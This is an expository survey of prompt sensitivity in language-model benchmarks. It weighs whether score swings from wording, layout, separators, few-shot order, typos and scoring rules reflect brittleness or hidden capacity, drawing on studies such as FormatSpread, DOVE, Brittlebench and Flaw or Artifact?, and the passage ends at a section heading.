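# Prompt sensitivity in language models: brittleness or hidden capacity

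## What prompt sensitivity is and why it is read in two ways

A language model is a computer program that takes text, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and writes by adding one piece after another. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. If a tester keeps the questions but rewords the instruction, changes the surrounding punctuation or swaps the solved examples shown first, the same model may get a noticeably different score. Prompt sensitivity is this change in a model's answers or score when the prompt (the text the model receives) changes but the task and its correct answer do not.

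Some researchers take such swings as a sign that the model's command of the task is shallow. People who test models for dangerous abilities look at the same scores and tend to worry instead about underestimating the model, since a low score may come from a poor prompt.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, each with an answer that the test's makers consider correct. Using it to score a model requires deciding which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls these decisions the "evaluation protocol". The network's members are nine governments and the European Union.

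The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which the testing software inserts each item. One template might consist of the word "Question", a colon, the item, and then "Answer" on a new line. Another might open with a sentence about sitting an exam. The tester can also put solved examples, called few-shot examples, before the item; a zero-shot prompt has none. A meaning-preserving change to the prompt, such as replacing a colon with a dash, alters neither the correct answer nor the information available for reaching it. Adding a hint doesn't qualify because it supplies new information. Few-shot examples are harder to classify because they show what form the answer should take but can also teach the method.

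The wording of an instruction can also change which part of a task it emphasizes. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varies only the instruction and keeps the model, item, decoding procedure and output format fixed. One of its tasks is to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. An instruction that stresses support and one that stresses conflict draw attention to different relations between the same two sentences. If results differ between two such prompts, the model may have interpreted the task differently rather than been unable to do it.

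Scores also depend on the decoding setting, which governs how the software picks text from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable next piece, so a second run gives the same or nearly the same replies. At higher temperatures it samples, drawing at random with a preference for probable pieces, and one template can yield 52 right answers on one run and 55 on the next. A tester who samples has to run each template several times before attributing a small difference to the wording. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) distinguish two checks in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of weaknesses in language model testing. Rerunning a template checks whether the computation repeats, while changing the instruction, the answer order or the examples checks whether the measurement is robust. At a minimum, they want studies to publish the exact template, the decoding settings, the item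 order policy, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores.

Last, a scoring method decides whether an answer is right. In log-likelihood scoring, the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, and the model writes no reply. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses items such as "The archer released the", with "arrow" and "interview" as the possible endings. The model gets this item right if it gives "arrow" the higher probability. With two options, the chance floor, which is the score that guessing would produce under the same scoring rule, is 50 percent.

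The alternative is to let the model write and then extract its answer from the text. This is closer to ordinary use but harder to automate. "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "option (c)" may all be the same correct answer, and a program that searches for only one of them can miss the others. For tasks with many acceptable replies, testers write a rubric (a list of grading criteria) and often have another language model apply it.

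### One model, two scores

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with template A and 70 with template B. Each question calls for a short written answer, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score, and both templates are run at temperature 0. These numbers are invented, but larger gaps have been reported. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a case from 2023 in which formatting alone changed a model's score by as much as 76 points.

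*POSIX* (2024), a paper that proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, describes a simpler measure from earlier work called performance spread: the highest average score across a set of templates minus the lowest. Here the spread is 30 points. It conceals a good deal. The two templates may share as many as 40 right answers, in which case B keeps everything that A got right and adds 30 items. Or they may share only 10, in which case 30 items come out right under A alone and 60 under B alone. Between 30 and 90 items therefore switch between right and wrong, and the totals cannot reveal how many. (Luck in the choice of items is an unlikely cause in either case. If the templates were equally good, a split as lopsided as 60 to 30 would turn up about twice in a thousand tries.)

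A count by item recovers some of what the totals hide. Kim and colleagues compute the share of items that receive different answers under at least two of the prompts:

share changed = (number of items with two or more different answers across prompts) ÷ (number of items)

This also catches items on which the model switches from one wrong answer to another. *POSIX* adds that the probability the model assigns to a reply can change a lot between prompts even when the reply stays the same.

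A skeptic sees the gap between 40 and 70 as brittleness. A person who knows the capital of Australia knows it however the examiner lays out the page. If at least thirty answers change with the layout, the model's success depends on incidental features of the prompt and disappears without them. On this view, 70 overstates what the model knows.

An evaluator of dangerous abilities worries about the 40. If the questions were about producing a pathogen, a laboratory that had tried only template A would report that its model gets most of them wrong, but anyone who found template B would get the other result. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort to make a model show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, tools or training. The laboratory's mistake is under-elicitation, and the ability that template A did not reveal is hidden capacity, which some papers call latent capability.

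### All prompts or some prompt

The disagreement is partly one of logic. Let P be a set of k ordinary prompts for a task, the sort that different users might write and mean the same thing by. Let s(p) be the model's score with prompt p. The skeptic asks whether the model succeeds under all of them, and so looks at the average and the minimum:

average = [s(p₁) + s(p₂) + … + s(pₖ)] ÷ k

minimum = the smallest s(p) for any p in P

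The evaluator asks whether some prompt brings success. The relevant set is wider, because a determined user will try long instructions, solved examples and odd phrasings that nobody would call ordinary. Call it Q:

maximum = the largest s(q) for any q in Q

If A and B are the only prompts tried, the model's average score is 55, its minimum is 40 and its maximum is 70. For any pass mark from 41 to 70, the model does not succeed under all ordinary prompts, but it does succeed under some prompt.

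A single bad result refutes the claim that the model succeeds under every ordinary prompt. A single good result shows that some prompt works, but no run of failures can show that none does. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that despite years of research nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one for a task, and counts this among the reasons why tests may understate ability. The 70 is therefore only a lower bound on the evaluator's maximum. The skeptic's figures also have a weakness, because they depend on who decides which prompts are ordinary, and one garbled template in P can sharply lower the minimum.

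Both questions can also be asked item by item. If A and B share 35 right answers, then 75 items are right under at least one template. The possible summaries are 35 (right under both), 40 (the worse template), 55 (the average), 70 (the better template) and 75 (right under at least one). The 75 should be treated with caution, because no single prompt achieves it and, where guessing can succeed, lucky guesses raise the total as a tester adds prompts. The same choice arises in tests of whether attackers can get round a model's safeguards, and Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to specify whether they count success per attempt or over all attempts together.

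Which number to report depends on what the test is for. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science requires the same scoring criteria throughout but lets the choice of prompt depend on the test's purpose. A tester comparing prompts holds everything else constant, while one looking for the upper bound of a model's capability may revise the prompt over successive runs, documenting each change. A test of a customer service product should use prompts like those that customers write. *POSIX* points out that for such users the less sensitive of two models is generally preferable, even if both do equally well on standard benchmarks. Consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* from NIST, the US standards institute, which opened its own draft guidance for comment in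 January 2026.

The two sides disagree mainly about what their numbers show. A skeptic usually wants to conclude from a model's lowest score across prompts that it lacks the ability, while an evaluator usually wants to conclude from the highest score that it has the ability. Neither score is enough on its own to support the conclusion.

### Competence and performance

Linguists also infer ability from behaviour. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Noam Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no limits of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist has to infer from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

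In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines. He wrote mainly about programs that classify images, but his examples come from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. Poor control of their hands had masked the knowledge. In the contrasting example, researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because apes lack the vocal tract for English. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was safer to conclude that he lacked the competence for language.

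Evaluators who suspect hidden capacity treat template A like the baby's hands, as a case of competence without performance. Skeptics can suppose the other half of Firestone's distinction, performance without competence. On that view, template B may happen to supply cues that lead the model to right answers in a way that has little to do with knowing the subject. A more radical skeptic rejects the distinction for language models altogether. Hu and Levy quote the linguist Roni Katzir on such models: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". As they understand him, a model's probabilities for the next word follow strictly from its design, its learned parameters and the preceding text, and the model always computes them. A person who trips over a long sentence can recover with more time, but Katzir argues that more time would not help a model.

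Hu and Levy suggest a different distinction, treating the probabilities that a model gives to words as competence and its answers to prompts as performance. For example, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", a tester can compare the model's probabilities for "is" and "are", or ask it in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question takes the same grammatical knowledge plus the skill of reporting on it, so a failed prompt does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Hu and Levy also note that worked examples, or room to write out a chain of reasoning, may correct a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that further resources are useless to it. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looks for competence in the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes between prompt and reply.

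The vocabulary is useful, but people can use it to excuse any failure. Psychologists could identify what held the babies back and design a test that avoided it. Anyone who claims that a model had the ability all along must likewise identify the obstacle in template A and show how to remove it without revealing the answers.

### Three explanations of a swing

There are three possible explanations for the thirty-point gap. The first is faulty measurement, where the model writes as many correct answers with A as with B, but the scoring rule misses some of those written with A. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests that a correct answer in an unexpected format may be marked wrong, so that what looks like a property of the model is a property of the test. In the other two explanations, the replies under A really are worse. Brittleness means that the model's success with B depends on incidental features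 of that prompt, while hidden capacity means that the model has a usable ability that A fails to bring out.

Four kinds of test bear on the choice. A researcher can score the same replies by a better method, or try the templates on new items. Brief fine-tuning, which is further training of the existing model on a small set of examples, shows how little it takes to raise the score under A. And a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read an answer from the model's internal activations, may find a correct answer that the reply lacks. The predictions are these:

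| Test | Faulty measurement | Brittleness | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scoring | The gap closes, most likely because A rises towards 70 | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| New items | The gap returns under the old scoring rule and vanishes under the better one | B loses much of its lead once the items change in form, or another template overtakes it | B stays near 70, also when the items change in form |
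| Brief training | Practice in the answer format raises A under the old rule; the better rule shows no gain | A few examples do little, and a larger number helps mainly on similar items | A few examples raise A to about 70, also on kinds of item absent from the training |
| Internal activations | The probe finds the right answer as often under A as under B, and the written replies contain it too | Where the reply under A is wrong, the probe finds little | Where the reply under A is wrong, the probe often finds the right answer |

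Better scoring can distinguish faulty measurement from the other explanations, but it cannot distinguish brittleness from hidden capacity. That requires new items, and the kind of item matters. Held-out items, which the researcher set aside while choosing the template, show whether B's lead was an accident of selection. A model could pass that check and still fail when someone rephrases the questions, so the table also includes items in a changed form.

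In both training and probing, the researcher may supply the ability being tested for. Training examples may teach the model the task, and a probe may learn to solve it using information in the activations that the model never uses. The predictions therefore concern how few examples are enough, how far the improvement spreads, and how simple a probe can be and still work. Firestone also cautions that looking inside a system does not avoid the problem of performance, because a constraint on the input also shapes the internal representations. For example, if template A leads a model to misread the question, its activations may contain a correct answer to a different question.

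Different parts of the gap may have different explanations. Of the thirty points, ten might be correct answers that the scoring program missed, another twelve might remain under every rewording once the model has seen two solved examples, and the other eight might disappear when the punctuation changes again. A researcher can't detect such a mixture from the totals of 40 and 70 alone, and would need the model's replies to each item under both templates.

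## How far wording, layout and examples move scores

The 76-point swing that Ulurmak and Kurban describe is an extreme case. The researchers who found it tried ten layouts per task, and the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. Other kinds of prompt changes also produce many small shifts and a few very large ones.

### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar of prompt formats, which is a set of rules for building formats out of parts. The basic part is a field:

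field = descriptor + separator + text

In the field "Passage: …", for example, "Passage" is the descriptor, the colon and space are the separator, and the passage itself is the text. A string such as a line break or two vertical bars joins one field to the next. The rules permit changes to the descriptor's capitalization, the separators, the joining strings and the numbering of answer options. "Passage: … Answer: …" may become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but "Passage" can't become "Text". If the options change from A and B to I and II, any instruction that mentions them changes too. The few-shot examples and their order stay fixed.

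Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The 76-point gap occurred with LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting they tried.

One task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a short passage concerns. Accuracy was 4.3 percent with a colon after "passage" and another after "answer", and 82.6 percent without the colons. Random guessing among four labels gives 25 percent, so the format with colons must have biased the model towards wrong labels. Those figures come from log-likelihood scoring. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the start of the written reply, the ranking reversed, with accuracy of 61.2 percent with the colons and 33.2 percent without them.

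Such large changes are uncommon. When the researchers changed one element at a time, 11 percent of the changes moved accuracy by five points or more under log-likelihood scoring. But the effects were hard to predict. Over two successive changes, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order. A tester therefore can't expect to find the best format through a series of small improvements.

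Their search program, FormatSpread, handles this by treating formats like slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of items. If the model gets r of the B items in the batch right, the distribution for that format changes as follows:

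Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + r, β + B − r)

Here α and β act as running counts of right and wrong answers, with starting values that express a first guess. Promising formats soon get most of the tests. Halfway through the budget, the program switches to searching for the worst format, reusing its earlier results.

With 320 formats and 1,000 items, a complete test would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread needed 40,000, which made it practical to test larger models. LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with GPT-3.5's median. Because the researchers couldn't see all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, they scored its written replies instead. Scoring the open models this way widened their gaps, so the difference in scoring probably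 doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 was steadier.

The models agreed only weakly on which formats were good. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second in 56 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models, while chance would give 50 percent. Testing all models with the same format will favour some of them by accident. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 percent probability that their order reversed by at least two points under another.

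In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large effects from a still smaller change. They varied only the character that separates one few-shot example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the compared models in first place.

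GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent when "@" separated the examples and 33.0 percent when a question mark did, a gap of 45.6 points. Its average over all the separators was 69.3 percent, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few testers would separate examples with a question mark. The line break, which is much more common, was among the best separators in the study, but "#" and "&", which people also use to structure text, could do badly. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points, even though the added instruction gave no information about the test's 57 subjects.

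### Choice and order of few-shot examples

According to Su and colleagues, Yao Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering the same examples could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often did not suit another. Su and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which prompts with hundreds of examples made models much less sensitive to order.

*Order Matters* (2025) compares how much scores change when a tester chooses different examples with how much they change when the tester only reorders them. It covers open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and one small commercial model, GPT-5-nano. Average sensitivity was 0.0225 for changing the examples and 0.0197 for reordering them, a difference of only about 14 percent. The difference grew to 46 percent on tasks with open-ended replies.

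Two real prompts usually differ in several respects at once. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined five kinds of variation in multiple-choice items: six ways of numbering the options, seven separators between them, six orders of the options, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no examples or five. These combinations give 6,552 prompts per item. The researchers ran models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 7,800 items and produced a public collection of more than 250 million replies.

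On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, OLMo's score ranged from 1 to 99 percent across prompt variations. The order of the options may account for much of this range. One of the six orders puts the correct answer first in every item, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100 percent under that order. Scores differ less when they are averaged over all the other variations. For Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, the phrasing of the instruction changed this average by 8 points.

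In *DOVE*, adding five examples to the prompt consistently narrowed the range of scores, but the range still exceeded 20 points on every dataset plotted. *DOVE* also found that a model got some items right under every prompt and others wrong under every prompt, so prompt sensitivity comes from the remaining items.

### Paraphrase

According to the summary in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases on over 6.5 million instances with 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

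Rewording can also change answers without changing the score. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions did not detectably change any system's accuracy, but it changed the answers to between 8 and 23 percent of the items. A hospital using such a system could get a different diagnosis by rephrasing its question.

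*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a language model trained to reword factual questions so that other models get them wrong, while keeping the meaning the same. Its rewordings caused errors in GPT-5, though less often than in weaker models. Because the rewordings were designed to cause errors, ordinary users would probably see fewer.

### Typing errors and padding

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of prompt change on the same models. The study came out of Meta, and its current version dates from October 2026. It covers two commercial models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two involve writing code (HumanEval) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

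The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes add typos, delete small words such as "of", insert spaces, or split and merge words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. GPT-4o reworded the questions for the paraphrase group.

A language model acting as judge checked 2,400 samples of the riskiest word-level changes and found that five had removed crucial information from the question, for instance by splitting up "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller set and mostly agreed with the judge.

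The table gives each model's average score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks without few-shot examples, followed by the points it lost under the worst change in each group.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
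| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typical losses are smaller than in these worst cases, averaging about 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5 across all six word-level changes. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points, and padding the prompt with spaces raised it by 1.5.

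The typing errors are also more frequent than in most people's prompts, since by default the program gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. Under these errors, Claude fell from 78.6 to 74.4 and GPT-5 from 74.0 to 64.7. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of errors on two of the larger open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as errors increased, so fewer errors should lower scores less.

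GPT-5's figures need particular care because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, so it produced little or no reasoning text before answering. Its original score was lower than that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. The researchers describe the results as a lower bound on what GPT-5 can do under such changes. They also write that GPT-5 shows the largest declines, but in their table Llama 3.1 8B loses more on average.

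Some of the losses may come from how replies are scored. With few-shot examples, quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1 to 10.7 percent, far below what guessing among the options would give. Many of its replies probably lacked an answer in the form the scoring program required.

On the code benchmark, scores collapsed almost completely because models copied split words from the prompt into their programs. They wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run even though the intended logic is intact.

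The small losses in the last column of the table contrast with the results of *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering. Human rewrites and spelling errors both lowered those models' accuracy consistently over three runs. Romanou and colleagues suggest that their own paraphrases did so little harm because a language model may standardize the language when it rewords a question, making the question easier for other models. If so, machine-made paraphrases may underestimate how much the variety in human wording matters.

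A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, but that count includes swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, is more informative. Without few-shot examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models considerably, giving correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation mostly preserved the order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

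### Item difficulty and prompt effect

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompts. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly under a given prompt and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of Y over all items and prompts then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within items

The first part is item difficulty, since the model answers some items correctly more often than others. The second is the prompt effect, because it is above zero only when the model answers the same item correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others.

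Take two items and four prompts. The model gets the first item right every time (1, 1, 1, 1) and the second one right twice (1, 1, 0, 0). It has six right answers out of eight, an average of 0.75. For values of 0 and 1, the variance is the average times one minus the average:

total = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

The items' own averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall average:

item part = (0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 2 = 0.0625

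Within the first item nothing varies, and within the second the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

prompt part = (0 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.125

The two parts add up to 0.1875. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt part by the total to get what they call the brittleness score, which is two thirds here. For a whole model, they sum each part over the benchmarks before dividing. The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

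Each prompt ran only once per item, so the prompt part may include random variation between runs. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting the second item right under any prompt. Four runs could easily produce two right answers and two wrong ones, and the formula would attribute all of that variation to the prompts, even though they had no effect. With repeated runs, a researcher could measure variation between runs as a third part. Without them, the prompt part is an upper bound on the true effect of the prompts. The excess should be small for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature 0, but it may be larger for a model that samples its replies.

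The score also depends on the items and the prompts. Heavier typing errors would raise it. So would a benchmark on which the model finds most items about equally hard, because differences between items would then account for less of the variance. On MMLU and GPQA, prompt effects accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in how consistently they answer when the prompt changes. Guessing is another possible explanation, especially on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option each time the prompt changes.

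The formula can't distinguish between those explanations because it treats success and failure symmetrically. An item that the model gets right under three of four prompts has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and so does an item that it gets right under only one. The first may reflect concealed knowledge and the second a lucky guess. Despite its name, the brittleness score measures instability, and it would be the same whether the cause was hidden capacity or a faulty scoring rule.

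### Model size and reasoning

Larger models tend to be less sensitive to prompts, but the evidence does not support many researchers' assumption that they would outgrow this sensitivity. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), sensitivity falls systematically as models within one series get larger. It is also lower in models with additional training to follow instructions, and it drops substantially when a first solved example is added to the prompt. *Order Matters* likewise finds larger models slightly steadier when the examples change, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than the smaller models in the comparison.

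Su and colleagues, however, found Llama-3.1-70B no steadier than the 8B version when they changed the separator, and on a test of common sense the gap between its scores was wider (40 points against 29.1). In *Brittlebench*, the average loss over the four groups halves from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B (11.5 to 5.7 points), but among the Qwen3 models the middle size loses most. Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest average loss, 2.6 points. Size seems to help with some changes but not others, so a study that tests only one kind of change can easily find either result.

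Letting a model reason before it answers reduces its sensitivity to prompt changes only modestly. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning on prompts with typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces. Its accuracy rose, but its average loss from the changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports the most favourable result, finding no significant difference between two wordings of an instruction about how a model should format its reasoning. It concludes that reasoning models are largely insensitive to wording, but it tested only one alternative prompt on three models, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

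*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on models that use images to judge how well a robot did its task. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's judgments steadier when the wording was paraphrased, but it did not consistently help across the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested three open models of the same generation, Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, on grading texts with 16 versions of a rating scale, each at three levels of reasoning. Raising reasoning from the lowest level to the highest reduced sensitivity only slightly on average. For Qwen3.8, the share of texts that changed category when the range of the scale changed rose from 19.1 to 22.0 percent. Changing the rating scale is a harsher test than changing a separator, because it alters the form of the answer as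 well as the prompt.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability. It reworded 262 questions about decisions and detected no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of replies with the choice under study fell from 14.7 to 11.7 percent, and the margin of error allows for a fall of about six points. This study and the previous one show that some 2026 models still respond to the form of a prompt. Because neither study's questions have correct answers, the results can't be converted into points lost on a benchmark like MMLU.

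## When the scoring rule or the required answer format causes the swing

When Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell below chance, probably because the measurement was faulty. Since 2025, researchers have disputed how much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how replies are scored.

### How a right answer comes to count as wrong

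In the earlier question about the capital of Australia, Canberra is option C. The model replies "Answer: C" when the template asks for the form "Answer: [choice]", but "Canberra, where Parliament sits" when the template ends with "I select:". A program that searches for "Answer" followed by a letter finds no match in the second reply. If it counts a missing answer as wrong, the model loses a point for a correct answer.

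Testers therefore give the program several patterns to try in turn. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five, including "the answer is" followed by a letter, and a letter with a closing bracket at the end of a line. The reply "I'd go with the second one" matches none of them. A pattern can also find an answer that the model never gave. In "The answer is a gas, so C", the pattern for "the answer is" would pick out the "a", because it ignores case. The study uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer from each reply, with the patterns only as a fallback.

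For short written answers, some benchmarks measure the overlap of words with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words in the reply appears in the reference (precision 0.5), and one of the two words in the reference appears in the reply (recall 0.5). The usual measure, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5

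The model loses half the credit for spelling out a number.

Log-likelihood scoring avoids searching through text but can fail in another way. Suppose the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token after the prompt, but the model is about to write "The correct answer is C". The model gives "The" a probability of 96 percent and the four letters 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 percent. The program records A, which may reflect little more than how often English sentences begin with the word "A".

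*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a case on MMLU. A model scored 75.80 percent with a plain prompt, five solved examples and the usual comparison of probabilities. The same model scored 21.10 percent on the same questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, when the tester put the question inside a chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns) and compared the letters at the first position of the reply.

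A third arrangement never shows the model the options together, which makes a question like "Which of these is heaviest?" hard to answer. According to Borchmann (2025), this is the main reason ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, looks harder for modern models than its companion set, ARC-Easy. He found that letting models compare the options also greatly narrowed performance gaps on SIQA, which asks about social situations, and produced better-than-human results on OpenbookQA, another science test.

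### Replacing the rigid rule with a judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Andong Hua, Kenan Tang and colleagues tested whether rules like these had exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They ran four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three require written answers to story-comprehension questions (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

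Each benchmark had twelve templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, in how they asked for the answer and in their option labels, which were letters in eight templates and numbers in four. The researchers first scored the results by a conventional rule, which was log-likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice sets. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

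On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the average was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25. The log-likelihood scores must have clustered near the two ends of their range, since twelve scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.90 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. This pattern looks more like a scoring rule missing the model's answers under certain templates than a model gradually losing its knowledge of science.

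Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 under the judge, which can't be right. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can differ by at most about 0.025, so the standard deviation is the figure to use.

They measured the stability of the models' ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, computed for every pair of templates and then averaged:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (K × (K² − 1))

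K is the number of models. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives two squared differences of 1, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. The table gives the averages and the share of items on which human readers judged the model's answer right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge | Items with the same verdict under all templates |
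|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models under both methods. Adding the commercial models raises the judge's correlations to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90, but any ranking looks steadier when it includes stronger models that nearly always rank first. Among the open models alone, the judge still brings a large improvement on ARC-Challenge, where the remaining changes in order are easy to explain because Llama-3.1 and Ministral are less than a point apart. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the open models still changes a good deal from template to template.

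The scores of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B, also varied much less under the judge. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and its average rose from 0.37 to 0.56. Hua and colleagues conclude that such variability was always an artifact of evaluation and that newer models did not have to overcome it.

### Limits of the judge experiment

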